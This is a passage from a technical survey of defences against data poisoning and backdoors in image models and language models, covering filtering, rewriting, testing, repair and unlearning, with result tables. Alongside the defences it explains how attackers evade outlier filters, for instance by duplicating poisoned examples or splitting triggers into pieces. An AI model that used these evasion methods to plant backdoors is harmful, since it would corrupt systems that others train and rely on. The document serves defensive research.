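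Reddy and colleagues also compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers to unrelated questions. The gradients of insecure code were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. These models were already misaligned and had produced the harmful answers themselves, so the result is better evidence that gradients can help trace a failure than that they can help prevent one.

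Even a harmful example may contain useful text, so *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOSS, a method that removes individual tokens from the loss. TOSS trains one model on harmful data and another on useful data, then drops the 10% of tokens whose loss under the useful model most exceeds their loss under the harmful one. Kaczér and colleagues used the same kind of loss gap to choose safe examples, whereas TOSS uses it to choose which tokens to leave out.

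The test data contained 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so 50% means no improvement. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Preferred, first safety test | Preferred, second safety test | Preferred, useful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop random tokens | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| Add safe examples | 51.5% | 64.6% | 50.5% |
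| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |

Adding a few safe examples did no better on safety than dropping tokens at random. TOSS did far better, but its harmful reference data seems to come from the same Anthropic collection as the harmful training examples. The comparison therefore suggests that having reference data similar to the poison is very useful, but it is weaker evidence about attacks unlike the reference data.

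### Rewriting the data before training

A language model can also rewrite every untrusted example to try to remove triggers and harmful content while keeping the useful part. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) retrieve the examples most similar to each untrusted one from a benign dataset, show them to the rewriting model as a guide, and fine-tune on the rewritten data.

They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rate:

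| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| CROW, a penalty on inconsistency between layers | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which filters the finished model's output | 49.0% |
| Rewriting without benign examples | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with benign examples | 30.7% |

Rewriting alone achieved almost four-fifths of the total reduction, and adding benign examples achieved the rest. The benign examples helped most on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where they lowered attack success from 45.9% to 31.2%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks still succeeded 44.6% of the time.

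In one timing test, rewriting with benign examples increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. CROW took 9.2 minutes, and CleanGen, which slows down every answer, took 33.7. Rewriting with benign examples also made harmful training examples without a trigger 55% less effective on average, while other rewriting methods made them 23% less effective.

Defences of this kind have limits. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 data-level defences in *Phantom Transfer* and found that some poison survived all of them.

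## Testing a trained model and repairing it

Some poison can get past every filter, so a defender also has to test the finished model. A good test measures accuracy on clean data, accuracy on rare groups, the attack success rate and the amount of clean data the defence discarded. It also takes the same measurements for three simpler approaches: no defence, training on the trusted set alone, and regularisation alone.

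If an attack rarely works without a defence, stopping it proves little. If training on the trusted set alone does as well as the full defence, the untrusted data wasn't worth the risk. If regularisation alone does as well, the trusted data added nothing. Ren and colleagues came close to this last result on images with random label errors, where giving the images random weights did almost as well as using trusted data.

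Suppose a company has 500 trusted emails and 50,000 untrusted ones. Half of its mail is spam, and 1% is hospital appointment letters. An attacker has poisoned 500 of the untrusted emails so that a trigger phrase gets spam delivered. These results are invented:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on appointment letters | Attack success | Clean emails discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.0% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
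| Trusted set alone | 88.0% | 60% | 2% | 49,500 |
| Regularisation alone | 96.0% | 80% | 75% | 0 |
| Data filter A | 96.5% | 45% | 3% | 900 |
| Data filter B | 95.5% | 93% | 6% | 4,000 |
| Block every email | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 49,500 |

Blocking every email gives the lowest attack success and using no defence gives the highest accuracy, so neither measure is enough on its own to choose a defence. Filter A looks best on the two measures together, but it loses more than half of the appointment letters. Filter B would be better for a hospital's patients, even though it discards more clean emails overall.

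A random test set would contain too few appointment letters to show this, so the company has to collect more separately. With 100 letters, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about five percentage points.

When researchers measure how often an attack succeeds, they usually leave out test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Otherwise, if a tenth of the test images were aeroplanes and the attacker's chosen label was "aeroplane", a perfect model would seem to fall for the attack 10% of the time.

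A defender doesn't know the real trigger, but can plant one and see whether the defence removes it. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, chose the settings for several defences this way, using a BadNets patch. But success against the planted trigger may not carry over to others. One repair method reduced the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 13%, but left another backdoor working 64% of the time.

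### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against poison designed to evade it. Koh and colleagues designed new attacks that got past all the filters they tested, although none of the older attacks they tried had done so. A defender who tested only the older attacks would have thought the filters worked. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised the error rate of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

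Some filters reject examples that are far from their neighbours. An attacker can get past a filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour by adding six copies of the same poisoned email. Each copy then has five neighbours at a distance of zero, however unusual the email is.

Other filters measure how far each point is from the average of its class, and a few copies of a poisoned point hardly change that average. To get past these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful poison that stays within the permitted distance. The search is manageable because, for the linear classifiers in the study, the attacker can place all the poison at two points without weakening it.

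Koh and colleagues also warn that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable. Their classifiers used a loss that falls to zero once the model fits an example by a wide enough margin, after which the example no longer affects training. A strongly regularised model may never fit the poisoned examples, so they continue to affect its weights.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence, which is the worst case. In a fair test, the attacker can redesign the poison after seeing the defence. If the defence still works, that is much better evidence than success against any number of older attacks.

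### What an attacker gives up to stay hidden

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that researchers have overestimated attackers by studying detection and repair separately. The more poison an attacker adds, the harder the backdoor is to remove but the easier it is to detect.

Their detector uses trusted images to make a repaired copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. Comparing the two helps because even a clean model has patterns that fool it. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that doesn't make this comparison, once reconstructed a "trigger" on CIFAR-10 that looked like an aeroplane.

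For each amount of poison, the experiment used 20 CIFAR-10 models, half of them trained on poisoned data. With five BadNets images among 50,000, the backdoor worked 69% of the time, and the detector's AUROC for telling poisoned models from clean ones was 0.56, hardly better than guessing. With 20 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 99% of the time and the AUROC rose to 0.80. Repairing a model poisoned with ten images lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two points for 2,000 images.

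This is consistent with the finding about outlier filters, because Koh and colleagues studied how to detect poisoned examples before training, while this detector examines the trained model. An attacker can hide every poisoned example from the filters and still leave a detectable backdoor in the model.

The trade-off also has limits. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack that splits the trigger into eight pieces. Each poisoned image contains one piece, and the attacker later uses several together. After repair with 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images, this attack still worked at least 35% of the time, although the detector usually flagged it. An attacker who controlled the whole training process succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector's AUROC was no more than 0.66.

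### Several attacks at once

Most tests of defences use one attack at a time, but a large dataset may contain poison from several attackers, because anyone can add data to a public website. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. This poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic signs. Models trained on the poisoned data learned all the backdoors to some degree and stayed accurate on clean images.

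One attack can make another more effective. A backdoor triggered by a single pixel worked only 1% of the time on traffic signs when used alone, but 93% of the time when used alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that one of those attacks, which used a patch in the same corner as the pixel, made the network more sensitive to that corner.

A defence that works against one attack can also fail against several at once. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs an unusually small trigger compared with the others, so no class stands out if attackers have targeted most of them.

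The researchers' own defence, BaDLoss, uses 250 trusted examples:

1. Train a model for 30 passes on all the data, including the trusted examples, and record the loss of every example after each pass.
2. Compare each example's series of losses with those of the 50 most similar trusted examples.
3. Discard the 40% of examples whose losses differ most from the trusted ones.
4. Train a new model on the rest.

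This can catch backdoors that a network learns either unusually slowly or unusually fast. Spectral Signatures, an older filter that uses no trusted data, removes the 15% of examples with the most unusual internal representations. In frequency analysis, the defender adds artificial triggers to trusted images and trains a detector on them.

| Dataset and defence | Accuracy | Average attack success | Most successful attack |
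|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.8% | 81.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures | 90.8% | 46.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, frequency analysis | 9.8% | 28.5% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, BaDLoss | 88.4% | 8.0% | 33.5% |
| Traffic signs, none | 97.1% | 89.2% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, Spectral Signatures | 96.6% | 80.8% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, frequency analysis | 97.4% | 73.9% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, BaDLoss | 94.8% | 10.3% | 49.3% |

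Frequency analysis ranks second on CIFAR-10 if judged only by attack success, but it discarded so much data that the model did no better than guessing.

The average also overstates how well BaDLoss protects a model, because an attacker needs only one backdoor that works. On traffic signs, one of the six still worked about half the time.

BaDLoss discards a lot of clean data as well. It removed 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, where only about 4,000 were poisoned, so at least about 16,000 of the removed images were clean, or about a third of all the clean images. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may suffer most and that an attacker could design poison to have normal-looking losses, but they didn't test either. They compared BaDLoss with no defence and with six other defences, but not with the trusted set alone or stronger regularisation.

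### Guarantees from a majority vote

No set of tests can cover every possible attack. A certificate instead proves that no poisoning within a stated limit could have changed the model's answer to a particular input.

One way to get a certificate is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has *n*_A votes and the runner-up has *n*_B, then *k* poisoned examples can't change the answer as long as

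$$n_A-n_B>2k$$

Suppose 100 models vote on an email, with 70 votes for "spam", 20 for "legitimate" and 10 abstentions. Twenty-four poisoned examples can't change the answer, because at worst they would reduce the vote to 46 against 44, but a 25th could produce a tie.

The defender has to assign each example to a part using only that example's content, for instance its hash. If the parts depended on the order of the data, inserting one example could move many others and affect many models. When an attacker alters an existing example, its hash changes and it may move to another part, which can affect two models, so an altered example counts twice.

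Guaranteeing protection against more poisoned examples requires more models, which leaves less data to train each one. Protection against 250 poisoned examples requires a gap of more than 500 votes, and so at least 501 models. If the defender splits CIFAR-10 among that many, each trains on about 100 images. Even with 1,000 training images, a network in Ren and colleagues' tests reached only 46.6% accuracy. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin note in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (2024) that voting certificates have worked well only on simple datasets such as MNIST.

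A certified answer can also be wrong, if most of the models that vote on it make the same mistake. A defender with a trusted test set should therefore measure certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified.

The guarantee reduces accuracy on rare cases, as differential privacy does. If the data contains ten correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam, they can influence at most ten of the 100 models, and the other 90 may outvote those ten.

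### Guarantees from denoised training data

Hong and colleagues certify a model against clean-label poison without splitting the data. They add random noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This is meant to also remove the attacker's tiny alterations. They then train a classifier on the cleaned images.

To get a certificate, the defender repeats the process many times with fresh noise and lets the classifiers vote. If σ is the strength of the noise and a share *p* of the classifiers would choose the winning answer, no change to the training images smaller than

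$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is about 0.32. The defender has only a sample of classifiers, so *p* is a cautious estimate and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

Hong and colleagues define an attack's size as the sum of the changes to all the training images, so an attacker who alters 500 images could change each by only about 0.0006 on average within the limit of 0.32. The certificate also doesn't cover wrong labels or extra images.

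The certificates required training 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10. This took 1.7 days on one graphics processor because each classifier trained in 15 seconds. If each had taken an hour, it would have taken over a year. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images ranged from 92% with the weakest noise to 58% with the strongest.

Denoising the data once and training one classifier also worked well, although this gives no certificate. One attack on a fine-tuned image network succeeded every time without denoising. Denoising with weak noise (σ = 0.1) cut its success rate to 4%, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. With σ = 0.25, the success rate was 0% and accuracy was 92.6%. When Hong and colleagues trained networks from scratch, attacks still succeeded 2% to 16% of the time despite denoising.

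### Further training and pruning

If a test finds a backdoor, a defender with trusted data can try to repair the model. The simplest method is to continue training it on trusted examples, often with weight decay as a regulariser. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, while training on the trusted examples maintains the weights needed for the real task.

Fine-Pruning instead removes the units that are least active when the model processes trusted images. A unit that responds only to the trigger should be inactive on clean images. But so should a unit that recognises a rare class missing from the trusted set, so pruning may make the model worse at recognising that class.

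Lukas and Kerschbaum's method continues training on trusted images with two extra terms in the loss. One term keeps the weights close to their old values, and the other pushes the model's internal representations of the classes away from their old positions. Training on the trusted images maintains the model's ordinary abilities, while nothing in the method reinforces the backdoor.

They compared the methods on networks with six different backdoors and stopped each repair before accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the training data is 500 images:

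| Backdoor | Before repair | Further training, 1% trusted | Further training, 5% trusted | Fine-Pruning, 5% trusted | Their method, 1% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 13% | 9% | 60% | 3% |
| Adaptive Blend | 94% | 45% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive Patch | 100% | 12% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial trigger | 98% | 64% | 13% | 95% | 1% |
| Reflections | 38% | 6% | 6% | 38% | 3% |
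| Warping | 29% | 14% | 8% | 16% | 4% |

Further training did much better than pruning, even with a fifth as much trusted data. Pruning probably failed because these backdoors used units that clean images also activate.

Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired only if attack success is 5% or less. On CIFAR-10, further training with 1% trusted data never repaired a model. On ImageNet, which has 1.23 million training images, their own method needed 2.5% trusted data, or about 31,000 images, to repair all six models. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

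They didn't train a model on the trusted images alone. But the repaired CIFAR-10 models kept about 93% accuracy, twice what Ren and colleagues got from 1,000 images, so the untrusted data was worth using.

Larger models may be harder to repair. Removing a backdoor from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, often lowered its accuracy by more than two percentage points, and sometimes by as many as eight. All these repairs also depend on a clean trusted set, since a few poisoned images in it can prevent them from removing a backdoor.

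### Unlearning poison that the defender has found

A defender sometimes finds the poisoned examples only after training. Machine unlearning is meant to remove their influence from the model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed unlearning mainly to delete people's private data.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the original training computation. The experiments used an image network on CIFAR-10, and a small language model, GPT-2, on film reviews. In most tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. No method removed every kind of poison.

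Simply continuing to train on the remaining clean data worked quite well against indiscriminate attacks:

| Poisoned images | Accuracy before repair | After further training on clean data | After retraining without the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Further training with almost 49,000 images known to be clean recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy that retraining would have restored. Most trusted sets contain far fewer images. Further training also usually failed to remove targeted poison, even though overall accuracy stayed high.

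Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples. It reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image network but not on GPT-2. It lowered the image network's accuracy to chance when used against the indiscriminate attack.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. In tests on simple linear models, poisoned examples moved the weights further than the same number of clean examples did, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also moved the weights in directions almost at right angles to the gradients of clean examples, so training on clean data hardly reverses the change.

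The study also found a weakness in the usual test of unlearning, which checks whether an attacker can tell that a deleted example was in the training data. The researchers added random noise to some training images and recorded it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model's gradients still lined up with that noise. Most methods passed the usual test, but traces of the noise remained in all the models.

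Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. Thota and Nilizadeh poisoned 10% of the data for text-summarising models, then used gradient ascent to repair them. This reversed nearly 85% of the damage on average and took minutes, while retraining took hours. The poison changed how the models wrote in general, for instance by making them copy more from the source text. Such a change may be easier to undo than an error on one chosen input. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type of attack. One method kept an image network accurate while unlearning 2,500 flipped labels but not while unlearning 5,000. *Position* (2026) still treats the failures as evidence that unlearning often leaves poisoned behaviour in place.

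### When the defender has found only part of the poison

Defenders rarely find all the poison, and retraining without the part they find may not remove a backdoor. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor with 1% of the training images. When they removed 80% of the poisoned images and retrained from scratch, the new model learned the backdoor again. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so 100 would remain. Lukas and Kerschbaum needed only 20 for a success rate of 99%. By their figures, a defender who found 495 of the 500 would still leave enough for a backdoor that works 69% of the time.

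A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening avoids retraining. It estimates how important each weight is to the poison the defender has found, *F*ᵢ, and to the training data as a whole, *D*ᵢ. If *F*ᵢ is more than α times *D*ᵢ, it multiplies the weight by

$$\min\left(\frac{\lambda D_i}{F_i},\,1\right)$$

where α and λ control how many weights it changes and by how much. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the poison shrinks to 5% of its value. The undiscovered poison has little effect on *D*ᵢ because it is a tiny part of the dataset.

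Goel and colleagues found that this could remove the backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison, but it also damaged the model. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved the importance estimates and increased the dampening gradually until the model stopped giving the known poisoned images the attacker's label. They tested cases where the defender had found anything from a single poisoned image to all of them:

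| Method | Poison removed, on average | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | – |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

Potion needs no verified clean images, only some verified poison.

Both dampening methods assume that the poison's effect is concentrated in a few weights. That is plausible for a backdoor, because all the poisoned images share a trigger. Random label errors share no such feature, and Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) found in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that Potion fails on them even when the defender has identified them all. Selective Synaptic Dampening also failed when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10.

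REM adds new units to the network during unlearning, directs the effect of the remaining corrupted examples into those units, and then removes the units. It did well on random errors, swapped classes and backdoors when between 10% and 100% of the corrupted data had been identified. It has been tested only on small images, and not against an attacker who knows how it works.

Another approach strengthens the backdoor in order to locate it. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the defender fine-tunes the poisoned model on more images with the trigger, measures how the weights change, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. This is simplest when the defender knows the trigger. The paper also covers a defender who has only a small clean set.

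### When to retrain from scratch

Retraining is safer than repairing the model when the defender can remove all the poison and has enough compute to retrain. If the poison came from one supplier, for instance, the defender can discard everything from that supplier, including its clean examples. Retraining is also safer after a targeted attack if the defender doesn't know the target, because no test could confirm that a repair had worked.

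Retraining can also make sense when some random label errors remain. The model may memorise them again, but they mostly affect its predictions on those examples and inputs close to them. A defender who removes four-fifths of the errors and retrains should get a better model.

Even a few remaining poisoned examples can teach a model the backdoor again. If the defender has found only some of the poisoned examples and can't trace their source, retraining on the remaining data may waste computation. It is better to use the known examples to search for more, as SAGE does, or to repair the existing model and test it with the known trigger. If the backdoor remains, the defender can fall back on a smaller model trained only on trusted data.
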